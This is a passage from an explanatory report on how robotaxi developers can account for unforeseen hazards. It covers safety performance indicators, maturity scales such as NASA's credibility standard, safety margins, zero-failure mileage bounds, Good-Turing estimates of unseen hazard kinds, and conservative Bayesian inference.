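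In one of their examples, a developer argues from test results that a car's object detection meets its safety requirement. The challenge to this argument is that detection may perform worse in operation, so the developer counts missed pedestrians per 1,000 miles across the fleet and responds if the rate exceeds the test result by 10%. A 10% deterioration would not yet breach the requirement, because the car met it comfortably in the tests. But the test results would no longer describe how the car performs on the road, and engineers would need to find out why.

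The other triggers include camera images with light levels or colours outside the range of the test data, a camera that has gone more than six months without calibration, and an unapproved software version. When a trigger occurs, engineers trace the affected branches of the safety case. They may be able to write a rebuttal, for instance arguing that other sensors compensate for the weak one. Otherwise they have to act, perhaps by lowering the vehicles' speed or keeping them out of certain areas.

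The method gives every monitor a documented purpose, and an assessor can ask why a particular claim has no monitor. Its main limit is that engineers look for events that could "foreseeably" occur. This matters more for narrow challenges, such as one about lorries that carry stop signs, than for broad ones. A team can write a broad challenge, such as worse performance than in testing, without knowing the cause.

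Counting missed pedestrians is also harder than the example suggests, since a car cannot report a person it has not detected. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (Schubert, Loba and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem for a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. Safety engineers want to know the probability of a missed detection. The developers of the perception software propose substitutes the car can measure, such as disagreement among several versions of the recognition model, the weather, the time of day and the car's speed.

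Their process combines this search, which starts from safety requirements, with one that starts from the components. The specialists list how each function can fail, for example through a plastic bag over the camera lens or an overheating processor, and propose measurements that would reveal each failure. Coordinators merge the indicators from both searches into one log, remove duplicates and record each indicator's unit, range and uncertainty. The team used the process in autotech.agil, a German research project with about 40 partner institutions, and found that clear roles helped because engineers had often been unsure what information others needed from them.

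The process covers measurements inside the vehicle but not thresholds or fleet-level monitoring, so its output is not yet a complete SPI. A substitute measurement also adds an assumption, in this case that versions of the model will disagree when a person is missed. If all versions confidently miss the crawling person, they do not disagree, and the indicator stays normal.

### The argument for relying on SPIs

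A developer who relies on SPIs to keep the safety case valid is making another safety argument, and that argument can be wrong too. Ratiu and colleagues state it as three claims: the developer defines suitable SPIs, collects and analyses violations, and responds adequately.

For the definition to be adequate, lagging SPIs must cover every loss, incident and near miss of the whole vehicle. Leading SPIs must predict losses early enough for the company to react, and the set must cover all the important parts of the safety case. The developer must also keep the SPIs up to date as the product and its surroundings change.

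Vehicles have to record and transmit SPI data reliably. Engineers then have to analyse the root cause of each violation and look for trends and for correlations with data outside the SPIs. How quickly they must do this depends on the size of the fleet. A dangerous situation that arises once per million kilometres will occur about once a year in a fleet of ten cars each driving 100,000 km a year, but every three or four days in a fleet of 1,000.

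The company can respond by changing the safety case and its SPIs, the way the fleet operates, or the product itself. It might shorten maintenance intervals, close an area to its cars, retrain the perception software or, in an extreme case, ground the fleet.

Ratiu and colleagues raise 11 objections to their own argument. The most basic is that no set of SPIs may be sufficient for a complex product in an open and changing world. They also object that claims may fail too often without violating their SPIs, that nobody can guarantee in advance how well leading SPIs will predict losses, and that a safety case may be too large to cover. Other objections are that, after a violation, the team may run out of time or fail to find the cause, and the revised SPIs may predict no better than the old ones.

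A company can reduce most of these problems with more indicators, better diagnosis or more staff. Those measures can't resolve the open-world objection, because the company would need to know every hazard to show that its SPIs cover them all. It can, however, find out during operation where its SPIs have proved insufficient.

### Indicators for the SPI system

Ratiu and colleagues propose eight "meta-SPIs", which monitor how well the SPIs work. The most informative one detects a loss that occurs even though no SPI lower in the safety case has been violated. Suppose a robotaxi injures someone while every indicator for detection, braking, following distance and maintenance is within its threshold. The company then knows that its leading indicators do not cover every way harm can arise.

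This meta-SPI could also help measure how often a developer learns of a hazard only from a crash. If 12 of a company's 20 losses occurred without an earlier violation, its leading indicators gave no warning in 60% of cases. This figure would need careful interpretation, because a late detection can cause a crash even when the total number is within its threshold. Engineers would have to reconstruct each loss to decide whether an indicator was missing, a threshold was too loose, or the event was within the budget.

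A related meta-SPI can give a warning before anyone is hurt by detecting a violation high in the safety case without any violation beneath it. If cars enter pedestrian buffer zones too often while all the indicators for sensors and braking are satisfied, the developer needs more indicators at the lower level.

Other meta-SPIs show whether the organisation can keep up with violations. One detects a repeat violation before the team has finished analysing the last one, which suggests that the team has more violations than it can handle. Others detect violations whose cause nobody can find and violations that continue after a repair. If violations continue even after the company has restricted its fleet, it needs tighter restrictions immediately and may have to stop operating. Ratiu and colleagues call the set incomplete and leave its validation to future work.

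### Which unforeseen hazards SPIs can reveal

SPIs can reveal an unforeseen hazard because they test whether a claim holds, regardless of why it might fail. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, make this point about edge cases that a safety argument has overlooked, and recommend attaching SPIs to the argument's assumptions as well as its claims. In one of their examples, a machine uses an infrared camera to detect workers, so its developer has to assume that the camera can pick up body heat through clothes.

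Suppose workers receive new insulated jackets and nobody considers how they might affect the camera. If the company compares the number of people the camera detects with the number who pass through the gate, the two counts will diverge, and the team can discover the problem without having thought about jackets. If the team monitors only the camera's temperature and power supply, it will see nothing unusual.

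The SPIs would probably detect the lorry loaded with stop signs, because cars behind it would brake hard for no apparent reason, and hard braking is easy to record. A fire hose across a street is harder to detect. A robotaxi might roll over it slowly, without a collision or an abrupt stop, and interrupt the firefighters' water supply while still meeting every SPI about driving. To find the problem, the company would need to measure how its robotaxis affect the emergency services, or a firefighter would need to report the event to someone able to act on it.

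City authorities may therefore ask for measurements that a developer would not choose. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* proposes five stages, from testing with a safety driver to full commercial service. An operator's progress would depend on measures that include obstructions of first responders, unplanned stops and the number of vehicles that staff have to retrieve. These measures are SPIs only if they correspond to claims in the operator's safety case, but the operator could add such claims.

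A new hazard that causes one incident in 500 million km may never push the incident count over its threshold if the fleet is otherwise well within its budget. Engineers can find such a hazard only if they investigate individual incidents as well as totals. The first measurable effect of other hazards is an injury, so there is no time for a warning, but a lagging SPI can still help prevent further injuries.

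### Evidence from the field

There appears to be no published field trial of an SPI set, although developers may have unpublished results. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy planned to evaluate their monitors in operation as further work, and Herd and Heinemann note that SPI thresholds may need extensive tuning and validation in real applications. The San Francisco proposal includes only a simulated case study. Companies are nevertheless building SPIs into their requirements. For example, Uber (2025) includes a section on SPIs in its safety guidelines for companies whose autonomous vehicles operate on its platform.

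The closest thing to a field report is *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, which describes a BMW system that drives the car itself but can ask a human driver to take over. The paper acknowledges that the system's developers may have overlooked hazardous scenarios and describes monitoring customers' cars as a remedy. In its example, a team working around the clock analyses every manoeuvre in which a car brings itself to a safe state. If these manoeuvres cluster unexpectedly on one stretch of road, the company shuts the system down there.

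According to the paper, all parameters show that the system is operating "within the expected norms". The paper gives no thresholds, distances or numbers of violations, so readers cannot tell how large a problem the monitoring could have detected. To judge whether the indicators gave useful warnings, they would need those figures and a record of every loss and any SPI violation that preceded it.

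## What a maturity rating can record before deployment

Safety performance indicators yield no field data until vehicles are in service, but a city official or a fleet buyer has to decide before then, and maturity ratings could help. Two detailed scales come from nuclear weapons work and spaceflight, where engineers often cannot test the complete system and have to rely on computer models. Robotaxi developers need models too. The car uses them to predict what people nearby will do, and engineers use them to simulate drives that are too rare or dangerous to stage.

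### The Predictive Capability Maturity Model

*Predictive Capability Maturity Model for Computational Modeling and Simulation* (Oberkampf, Pilch and Trucano, 2007) proposed a scale for rating simulations of physical systems. The three worked at Sandia National Laboratories, which uses such simulations in its work on US nuclear weapons. An assessor scores six elements from 0 to 3. At level 0, confidence comes from personal judgement alone, while level 3 requires formal assessment and independent review. The table applies the scale to a simulation of a robotaxi braking on a wet road.

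| Element | Evidence for level 1 | Evidence for level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Representation and geometry | Main parts of the car, much simplified | Car and road as they really are, down to the relevant detail |
| Physics and materials | Some physical laws, adjusted to fit data from similar cars | Physical laws throughout, including how brake heat and friction affect each other |
| Code verification | Regular software tests, few comparisons with known solutions | All important algorithms tested against known solutions |
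| Solution verification | Rough estimate of numerical error | Small numerical errors in all important results, and key runs reproduced independently |
| Model validation | A few comparisons with loosely relevant experiments | Comparisons with closely relevant experiments, many of them predicted blind |
| Uncertainty and sensitivity | Uncertainties carried through to the result without sorting them by type | Chance variation kept separate from lack of knowledge, and the effect of every important input studied |

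Suppose nobody on the team knows that the first rain after a dry month lifts old oil and makes the road slippery. The two verification elements cover whether the computer solves the equations correctly, so a hazard missing from the equations affects neither score. The scores for representation and physics would fall only if an assessor noticed that the model left out the oil. Even if a test car happened to hit the oil and stopped much later than the simulation predicted, the validation score could stay at 3, because it measures how carefully the team compares the simulation with experiments, not how closely the two agree.

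Discovering a weakness can raise the maturity score. In an example from Oberkampf and colleagues, a team that had ignored uncertainty starts to study it and finds that variation in the strength of welded joints has a large effect. The uncertainty score rises from 0 to 1. The predictions are no more accurate, but the person using them now knows that weld strength affects them. Oberkampf and colleagues report that users commonly mistake a rising score for improved accuracy.

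They also advise against combining the six scores, comparing this to calculating a chain's strength by averaging its links. If managers insist on a summary, it should give the minimum, average and maximum. The minimum at least shows how weak the weakest element is, but the scale has no element for hazards missing from the model.

### NASA's credibility scale and technology readiness levels

NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) grew out of the agency's response to the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. It has eleven factors, each scored from 0 to 4 with no partial credit. The five factors for a model's development cover the source of its data, whether the software implements the model correctly, how well its outputs match reality, who reviewed it, and how the team managed the work. The six factors for a particular use of the model cover its similarity to earlier uses, the quality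 of the inputs, the treatment of uncertainty, the sensitivity of the results, review, and management.

Level 4 in validation requires the model's outputs to compare favourably with measurements of the real system, in its real environment, across its whole operating range. An unlisted hazard that turns up in testing can therefore lower the score, whereas on the Sandia scale it need not. If testing misses the hazard, the other criteria offer little protection. The top two levels for uncertainty require the team to account for "all known sources of uncertainty". For sensitivity, level 4 requires knowing the effect of more than half the variables, and a team can count only variables it has thought of. Test coverage has the same weakness. If a team describes its streets by speed, light and rain, its tests can cover every combination of the three and still miss another factor that matters.

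In its handbook to the standard, NASA (2026) notes that a spacecraft model cannot reach level 4 in validation before the first mission, because nobody has yet measured the real system in flight. NASA also applies the scale to machine-learning models that predict how a real system will respond. For these models, the evidence includes enough training data for the model's size, examples from normal and abnormal conditions, and checks for coincidental patterns. NASA also warns against training data so clean that the model cannot cope with noisy inputs. These requirements make sense for a robotaxi's software, but somebody has to decide which abnormal conditions to include.

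Technology readiness levels run from 1, where researchers have observed the basic principles, through 6, where a prototype has been demonstrated in a relevant environment, to 9, where the system has been proven in actual operation. A product moves up the scale through successful demonstrations under increasingly realistic conditions. An unlisted hazard can hold a product back if it spoils a demonstration, but the levels don't require anyone to look for it. Oberkampf and colleagues tried using readiness levels and other existing scales for simulations and found it unclear what the results meant or how to use them.

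### Why equal evidence gives equal scores

Suppose two suppliers sell pedestrian predictors, software that estimates where each person near a robotaxi will be in three seconds. Both suppliers have tested their products on the same 60,000 recordings of pedestrians from the ODD, with equally good results, and the same independent experts have reviewed both. On NASA's scale, both predictors score 3 for data, verification, validation, review, management and uncertainty.

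Predictor A relies heavily on which way a person is facing, while Predictor B relies on the person's path over the last second. Nobody at either company has thought about people who walk backwards, as removal workers do when they carry a sofa. If a worker backs towards the street, Predictor A will predict that the worker will move away from it. The tests did not reveal this because no recording showed anyone walking backwards. If one pedestrian in 200,000 walks backwards, the chance of finding none among 60,000 pedestrians is about 74%.

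The score is a function of the evidence on the listed criteria, *S* = *f*(*e*₁, …, *e*ₙ), so if every *e* is the same for both products, they get the same score. Only one of the products has the hazard, but a buyer cannot tell which one from the scores. Finer rating levels would not help, and an extra criterion would help only if it added evidence that differed between the two products.

A good assessor might spot a hazard that the criteria miss. *Development of a fourth generation predictive capability maturity model*, by Hills, Witkowski and colleagues, describes the Sandia scale as an expert elicitation tool, a structured way of collecting expert judgement. An expert who once worked for a removal firm might read the design notes for Predictor A and see the problem at once. That expert's knowledge is new evidence, and it puts the hazard on the list. The argument applies to hazards that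 remain unidentified after the experts have finished.

Maturity scores could still indicate which products are more likely to have serious unlisted hazards. Suppose 5% of products with high scores have such a hazard, compared with 30% of those with low scores. A city that always chose products with high scores would then avoid many of these hazards without knowing what they were. To find out whether any scale works this well, a regulator would need the scores of many products and a record of what later went wrong with each.

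A safety case frozen at release has the same limit. If both suppliers present the same claims, argument and test results, an assessor has no reason to accept one case and reject the other. A written argument gives reviewers more to challenge than a row of numbers, and they might ask, for instance, why facing direction should predict movement. But if nobody asks before release, the false claim stays in the frozen case. A company could also repeat a rating every month, so part of the supposed advantage of safety cases comes from comparing a case that is revised with a rating that is not.

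### Completeness uncertainty in nuclear risk analysis

Nuclear engineers face this problem too. In a probabilistic risk assessment, analysts describe sequences of events that could damage a reactor, estimate the probability of each and add them up. The total leaves out any sequence missing from the model. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), calls the resulting doubt "completeness uncertainty".

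Some omissions are deliberate. A plant's analysts may have left out earthquakes or accidents during shutdown, or may lack an agreed method for modelling the effects of ageing or of how the plant is organised. Under the NRC guidance, they can either extend the model or use a pessimistic estimate to show that the missing item adds little risk. A robotaxi company whose risk model omits hail could make such an estimate. If one kilometre in 100,000 is driven in hail, and the company assumes a crash for every 1,000 km driven in hail, then hail adds one crash per 100 million km. The company can compare that figure with the risk it is prepared to accept.

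This calculation is possible only because somebody thought of hail. According to the guidance, such estimates work only for known omissions. It leaves unknown ones to other methods, such as safety margins, and does not suggest that better documentation of the model would address them. A maturity rating could likewise list known omissions next to the score. NASA already recommends documenting any significant effects, scenarios or environments that an uncertainty analysis left out. A buyer could then see that nobody had tested the predictors in hail, but the list would not include hazards that nobody had foreseen, such as people walking backwards.

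### Scoring the search, the margin, past use and monitoring

The equal-evidence argument concerns listed criteria, so an obvious reply is to list better ones. Depending on its criteria, a rating can account for unforeseen hazards by naming one before deployment, by estimating the risk from those not yet seen, or by recording how well the developer can find and respond to them.

A criterion for the breadth of the hazard search might award level 1 for a workshop within the team, level 2 for a review of other fleets' incidents, and level 3 for a search by outsiders such as firefighters, road crews and wheelchair users. If the search identifies the hazard involving the removal worker, the assessor can name it before release and the supplier can correct it. Even if the search misses that hazard, the score gives some information about the company's ability to find hazards. However, a search is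 easier to document than to do well. A company could invite 20 outsiders, ask them only about the hazards already on its list, and still receive level 3.

Safety margins leave room for harm that nobody has described. In *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014) propose keeping the sum of the known risk and an allowance for the remaining risk below the safety target. To size the allowance, they compared the total risk early in several programmes with the part that analysts knew about, or could have calculated, at the time. Before the shuttle's 25th flight, on which Challenger was lost, the total was about five times the known risk. The ratio was about three for the early Atlas rockets and ten for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz family.

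The paper's nuclear example shows where the excess came from. The first full risk study of reactors, the Reactor Safety Study, predicted one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. The world has had three in about 15,000, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, which is four times the predicted rate. By the paper's count, only Fukushima came from a known risk, so known risks caused one core melt per 15,000 reactor-years, close to the prediction. The study had apparently estimated the known risks fairly well, and most of its error came from the risks it left out. With only three accidents, though, one more or one fewer would change the result considerably.

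Suppose a robotaxi company accepts one serious injury per 100 million km and adopts a ratio of five. Its known hazards may then cause at most one per 500 million km. A rating that checks for this allowance gives a crude estimate of the risk from unseen hazards. The historical ratios run from about one to ten, and nobody knows which past programme a robotaxi most resembles. The ratios also cover both hazards that engineers had missed and ones they had underestimated, and Benjamin and colleagues count both shuttle disasters as underestimated hazards. For hazards that nobody had identified, the right ratio could be smaller. Since the two suppliers would use the same ratio, the allowance would not distinguish Predictor A from Predictor B.

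A safety margin in the vehicle can do more. If the car slows down whenever anyone is within two metres of the kerb, regardless of the predictor's output, it may stop in time for the removal worker. An assessor can verify this rule without knowing why it will be needed. However, it lengthens journeys on every street with a pavement, and an operator under commercial pressure may want to relax it after a few months without incidents.

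Past use is the most persuasive criterion, since a product that has worked for years has already met many situations its designers did not imagine. Readiness level 9 records such use. On NASA's scale for models, a model gets level 4 for past use only if the proposed use is nearly identical to earlier ones and within the range of conditions in which the team has validated it. The Delta rocket supports using this criterion, because its designers started from the older Thor and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. Earlier failures had already exposed most of the surprises, and Benjamin and colleagues found that Delta's total risk at the start was roughly equal to its known risk.

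Before deployment, a new robotaxi has no such history of its own, but its components might. If Predictor A has guided delivery robots around a university campus for two years, the supplier can offer those years as evidence that common hazards would have come to light, which supports an estimate of the remaining risk. The supplier can also add any hazards that did appear to the list by name. But an assessor has to decide whether a campus is "nearly identical" to a city, and the difference that matters may be one that nobody considers, such as how often people there move house.

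A small change can also make a product's history of use misleading. After more than 80 shuttle flights, NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the external tank. More debris then struck the spacecraft, and the estimated risk of losing the crew rose by about 80%. A rating for past use would have been at its highest when the new hazard appeared.

The last criterion, readiness to monitor, concerns the company's ability to find and correct hazards after release. NASA's top level for managing a model's development already requires the team to use measurements and user feedback to improve it. The history of rocket programmes suggests that this ability is worth scoring. In those that Benjamin and colleagues studied, the probability of loss halved after about 40 flights, and they attribute the similar pace across programmes to a shared policy of removing each cause of failure as soon as it appeared.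 The programmes learned many of those lessons by losing a rocket, but a robotaxi company needs to learn from milder events.

Before deployment, an assessor can examine a company's monitoring plans but not their results. A drill would provide better evidence than the plans alone. With the company's consent, the assessor could have someone report a fictitious near miss to the support desk and time how long the report takes to reach an engineer who can restrict the fleet. A company that took three hours would deserve a higher score than one that took nine days.

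### What changes when the hazard appears in service

Suppose a city buys Predictor A for a fleet of 1,000 robotaxis, each of which passes 500 pedestrians a day. If one pedestrian in 200,000 is walking backwards, the fleet will meet two or three of them a day. Most of them stay on the pavement. After a few weeks, a removal worker backs off the kerb in front of a car, which brakes late and stops half a metre away. The operator publishes the recording, and an assessor scores both predictors again before either supplier has changed anything.

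| NASA factor | Both at release | Predictor A after the near miss | Predictor B after the near miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Verification | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Validation | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Review | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Management | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Uncertainty | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Predictor A loses a level in validation because its output no longer compares favourably with reality on every important point. A strict assessor might also judge that the recordings did not represent the city well enough and lower its data score. Verification stays at 3 because the software still does exactly what its designers specified. The independent review also took place as described, even though the reviewers missed the problem.

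Both products drop to 2 for uncertainty because walking backwards is now a known source of uncertainty and neither supplier has worked out its effect. Predictor B loses a level even though it would have handled the removal worker correctly. It regains the level once its supplier has tested it on people walking backwards. If the operator had not shared the recording, Predictor B would have stayed at 3.

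The supplier of Predictor A retrains the software, tests it on staged removals and regains both lost levels. It also sets up a permanent process for feeding field reports into its test data, which could earn it a 4 for management. A year after release, Predictor A could score higher than the predictor that never had the hazard. Its other five scores would be the same as at release, when it could not predict the path of a person carrying a sofa.

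## Statistical estimates of hazards not yet seen

A company can estimate the risk from unforeseen hazards without describing any of them. It drives its vehicles a long way, records what goes wrong and calculates how much risk probably remains from hazards it has not yet met. A rating that quantified this risk would need such an estimate. The simplest case is a test in which nothing goes wrong.

### What a test without failures can prove

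Suppose a fleet drives *n* miles without killing anyone, and every mile carries the same probability *p* of a death. The probability of a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is very close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. The 95% upper bound is the death rate at which a clean record would occur only one time in 20. Setting e^(−*np*) = 0.05 gives *np* = ln 20 ≈ 3, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After a million miles without a death, the operator can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below three per million miles.

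The bound covers deaths from every cause, listed or not, but it is loose. If a pedestrian predictor makes no dangerous error on 60,000 recorded pedestrians, the bound on its error rate is one in 20,000. In the earlier example, one pedestrian in 200,000 was walking backwards. The predictor could fail on every one of them and still have an error rate within the bound.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the US research institute RAND Corporation, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its cars are no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. This would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. To measure the death rate to within 20%, the company would have to observe about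 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Human drivers cause 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars are no worse on that measure.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) had already described the limit for software in general. Its best-known example is the requirement that civil aircraft have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that only just met the requirement would still have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years. By the 3/*n* rule, demonstrating this rate would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

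Finding and repairing faults during testing helps less and less as the testing goes on. Littlewood and Strigini show this with data from a command and control system. After 40 failures, the expected time to the next one was 289 units, and testing had taken 22 times that long. After 130 failures, the expected time had risen to 1,054 units, but testing had taken 70 times that long. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so each later repair removes a smaller part of the risk. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that better models could not overcome this, because a test of practical length provides too little information.

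*Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, a BMW paper, proposes reducing the mileage problem by testing the parts of a redundant system separately. In its example, a car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of its three sensors detect the person. In 1,000 encounters, one sensor misses nobody, another misses one person and the third misses two. If their misses are independent, the estimated probability that the car fails to react is about one in 90,000. Reaching the same estimate by testing only the whole car would require about 100,000 successful stops, about 100 times as many encounters.

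An unforeseen hazard can cancel that saving. Suppose one pedestrian in 10,000 is carrying a large sheet of mirrored glass that hides them from all three sensors. The true probability of failure is then ten times the estimate, but there is a 90% chance that none of the 1,000 test pedestrians was carrying such a sheet.

### Two systems with the same record

How much a long test reveals also depends on how many kinds of hazard make up the total risk. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a NASA workshop talk, Koopman (2018) compared two hypothetical self-driving systems. Each meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles. Its developer tests it for a billion miles, then fixes every kind of surprise that occurred.

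Two hypothetical self-driving cars each meet a surprise about once every million miles, and each is tested for a billion miles. The first has 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once every 100 million miles. The developer sees each kind about ten times and, with luck, fixes them all. The second has 100,000 kinds, each occurring once every 100 billion miles. Each kind has only a 1% chance of appearing during the test, so the developer sees and fixes about 1,000 of them. The other 99,000 remain, and the car now meets a surprise every 1.01 million miles, which makes it about 1% safer than before the test.

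The second system has a heavy tail, meaning that there are so many kinds of rare event that together they account for much of the risk. Its developer would have to keep driving and fixing for about 69 billion miles to halve the rate of surprises. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), a post that accompanied a position paper, Koopman warned that a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing might not work if the real world has a heavy tail. Whether it does is still an empirical question.

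The comparison assumes that each repair removes one kind of surprise, but a good engineer would try to remove several. After meeting the lorry loaded with stop signs, the team could teach the car to ignore any stop sign that is not fixed at the roadside, which would also deal with stop signs on posters and T-shirts. Koopman recommends generalising from road data in this way. But there are so many rare kinds of surprise that even if every repair in the second system removed ten instead of one, the interval would rise only to about 1.1 million miles.

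Each developer would report about 1,000 surprises in a billion miles, so a regulator who looked only at that number could not tell the two systems apart. The systems differ in how often their surprises repeat.

### The Good-Turing estimate

The Good-Turing method uses those repetitions to estimate the share of future surprises that will be of a new kind. The estimate is *N*₁/*N*, where *N* is the number of surprises recorded in the log and *N*₁ is the number of kinds that appear there exactly once. According to *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022), Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the method while trying to break the Enigma cipher during the Second World War.

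The estimate works because the next surprise on the road is in much the same position as one picked at random from the log. The picked surprise would have been new to a team that had seen only the other entries if, and only if, its kind occurs once in the log. The next surprise should therefore be new about as often as a logged surprise is the only one of its kind.

Suppose a surprise is of kind *i* with probability *pᵢ*. After *N* surprises, kind *i* is still unseen with probability (1 − *pᵢ*)^*N*, so the expected probability that the next surprise is of a new kind is the sum of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)^*N* over all kinds. The expected number of kinds seen exactly once in *N* + 1 surprises is *N* + 1 times that sum. *Forking* (2026), a study of overfitting in machine learning, gives this identity in an appendix. It holds for any mixture of common and rare kinds, and can be used without knowing how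 many kinds there are.

Applied to Koopman's two systems, the estimate gives the following results.

| After a billion test miles | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Surprises recorded | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Kinds seen | 100 | about 995 |
| Kinds seen exactly once | almost certainly none | about 990 |
| Estimated share of future surprises that will be new | close to 0 | 99% |
| Interval between surprises once the developer has fixed every kind seen | probably none left | 1.01 million miles |

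Dividing *N*₁ by the distance driven gives a rate. For the second system, 990 kinds in a billion miles means that the fleet should meet about one new kind of hazard per million miles. An assessor could calculate this figure before the public release, without identifying any of the 99,000 hazards that remain. It would be a better basis for a rating than a ratio taken from old rocket programmes, because it comes from the product itself. It would also differ between the two systems.

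The developer of the first system could use the estimate to decide when to stop testing. After 100 million miles, the log would contain about 100 surprises, including 37 of kinds seen only once, so the developer should expect 37% of future surprises to be of new kinds. By a billion miles, that figure would fall almost to zero. For the second system, it would fall only from 99.9% to 99% between 100 million and a billion miles, an early sign that more miles would not help much.

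Even with good data, a Good-Turing estimate gives only the total probability of everything unseen. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* points out that most of the theory does not cover the probability of any single unseen event. The estimate also counts a surprise that kills someone the same as one that causes a jolt. To convert one new surprise per million miles into an injury rate, the company must assume that new kinds are about as harmful as familiar ones, but rare situations might well be worse. The estimate is also unstable in a short log. With only 20 surprises, one more kind seen once changes it by five percentage points.

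*Forking* includes a test on real data, predicting how often a familiar run of text would continue in a way absent from the training data. The estimates followed the pattern closely but were 6 to 14% too low. That is quite accurate for estimating an unknown risk, though underestimating a risk is the more dangerous error.

### Uses in software testing and driving scenarios

Software testers already use the Good-Turing estimate. In fuzzing, a program receives many automatically generated inputs until one makes it fail. *STADS* (2018) treats this process like an ecological survey, with each distinct behaviour of the program as a species. The estimate gives the probability that the next input will reveal a new species. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) uses it as an upper bound on the probability of an error when no input has yet caused one, because the first error would itself be a new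 discovery.

A robotaxi company can make this estimate before its cars meet an unforeseen hazard. Suppose the cars have crossed a million junctions, and engineers have sorted the crossings by the positions and movements of everyone nearby. If 200 patterns occurred only once, about one in 5,000 future crossings should produce a pattern the fleet has never met. That rate is also an upper bound on how often the cars should meet hazards that come with a new pattern. The bound doesn't cover hazards that are missing from the recorded features, such as oil on the road at an otherwise ordinary junction.

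Software that learns from examples may need to encounter a situation more than once. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) estimates the probability of situations that a machine-learning system has encountered fewer than a chosen number of times. This extends the original calculation. According to *Cardinality Estimation Meets Good-Turing* (2015), the share of future events whose kind has so far occurred *k* times is about (*k* + 1)*N*ₖ₊₁/*N*. If a kind of surprise counts as covered only after five sightings, the uncovered share is about 3% for Koopman's first system and nearly 100% for the second.

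Research on driving scenarios has also used a related calculation, the coupon collector's problem, which is the problem of how many cereal packets a child must open to complete a set of picture cards. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) uses simulation to find how many samples a developer needs for every category of motorway scenario to appear at least once, with a chosen level of certainty. In Koopman's first system, seeing all 100 kinds of surprise would take about 519 surprises on average, or 519 million miles. In the second, seeing every kind would take about 1.2 million surprises, or 1.2 trillion miles.

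This helps a developer plan its test drives, but the number of categories has to be known in advance. The result shows whether the fleet has encountered every category on the list. For hazards missing from the list, the developer needs the Good-Turing estimate or a similar method.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

The 3/*n* rule ignores everything the company knew before the test. A robotaxi with a simple, thoroughly checked emergency braking system gets the same result from the same test as one without it. Bayesian statistics allows for such knowledge. The assessor first assigns a probability to every possible failure rate (the prior), then updates these probabilities as test results come in. But hardly any assessor can justify a complete prior, and when failures are rare, the estimate depends heavily on the parts the assessor could not justify.

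*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) adapts conservative Bayesian inference to this problem. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, for example 90% confidence that the car is at least 100 times safer than a human driver. Many priors fit that statement, so the method finds the one that gives the lowest confidence after the test and reports that confidence.

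For a test without a death, the worst prior is easy to describe. Let *ε* be the engineering goal, *θ* the assessor's confidence that the car meets it, and *p* the rate that the company wants to claim. A pessimist who accepts the 90% puts all of it exactly at the goal. The remaining 10% goes just above the claimed rate, where a bad car is hardest to expose. After *n* miles without a death, the pessimist's confidence in the claim is

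*θ*e^(−*εn*) / [*θ*e^(−*εn*) + (1 − *θ*)e^(−*pn*)].

With *θ* = 0.9, the company needs 69 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars are as safe as human drivers, a quarter of RAND's 275 million. If the assessor began with only 10% confidence that the cars meet the goal, the company would need 476 million miles. However far the cars drive, the method never supports a claim that they are safer than the goal requires, because the assessor gave no reason to believe that.

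The estimate therefore depends on where the 90% comes from. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, suggest asking what fraction of similar systems, checked in a similar way, turned out to be as good as their developers believed. A maturity rating could help answer this question. If regulators knew that 90% of products with the top score had later met their goals, the score would justify *θ* = 0.9 and reduce the testing needed by 200 million miles. Without such a record, the 90% is only an opinion about hazards nobody has found.

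With the same formula and 90% prior confidence, a single death during the test raises the total distance needed from 69 million miles to about 1.56 billion. In the worst case that the method considers, a car that meets its goal might be almost perfect, with one death per 10^15 miles. A death during the test would then be almost impossible for a good car, so it is strong evidence against the claim. For a claim that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers after 43 deaths, the 2020 paper gives about 5 billion miles by RAND's method and 79 billion by the conservative one. The gap is large because common statistical shortcuts contain optimistic assumptions that their users may not notice.

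### Failures of different types

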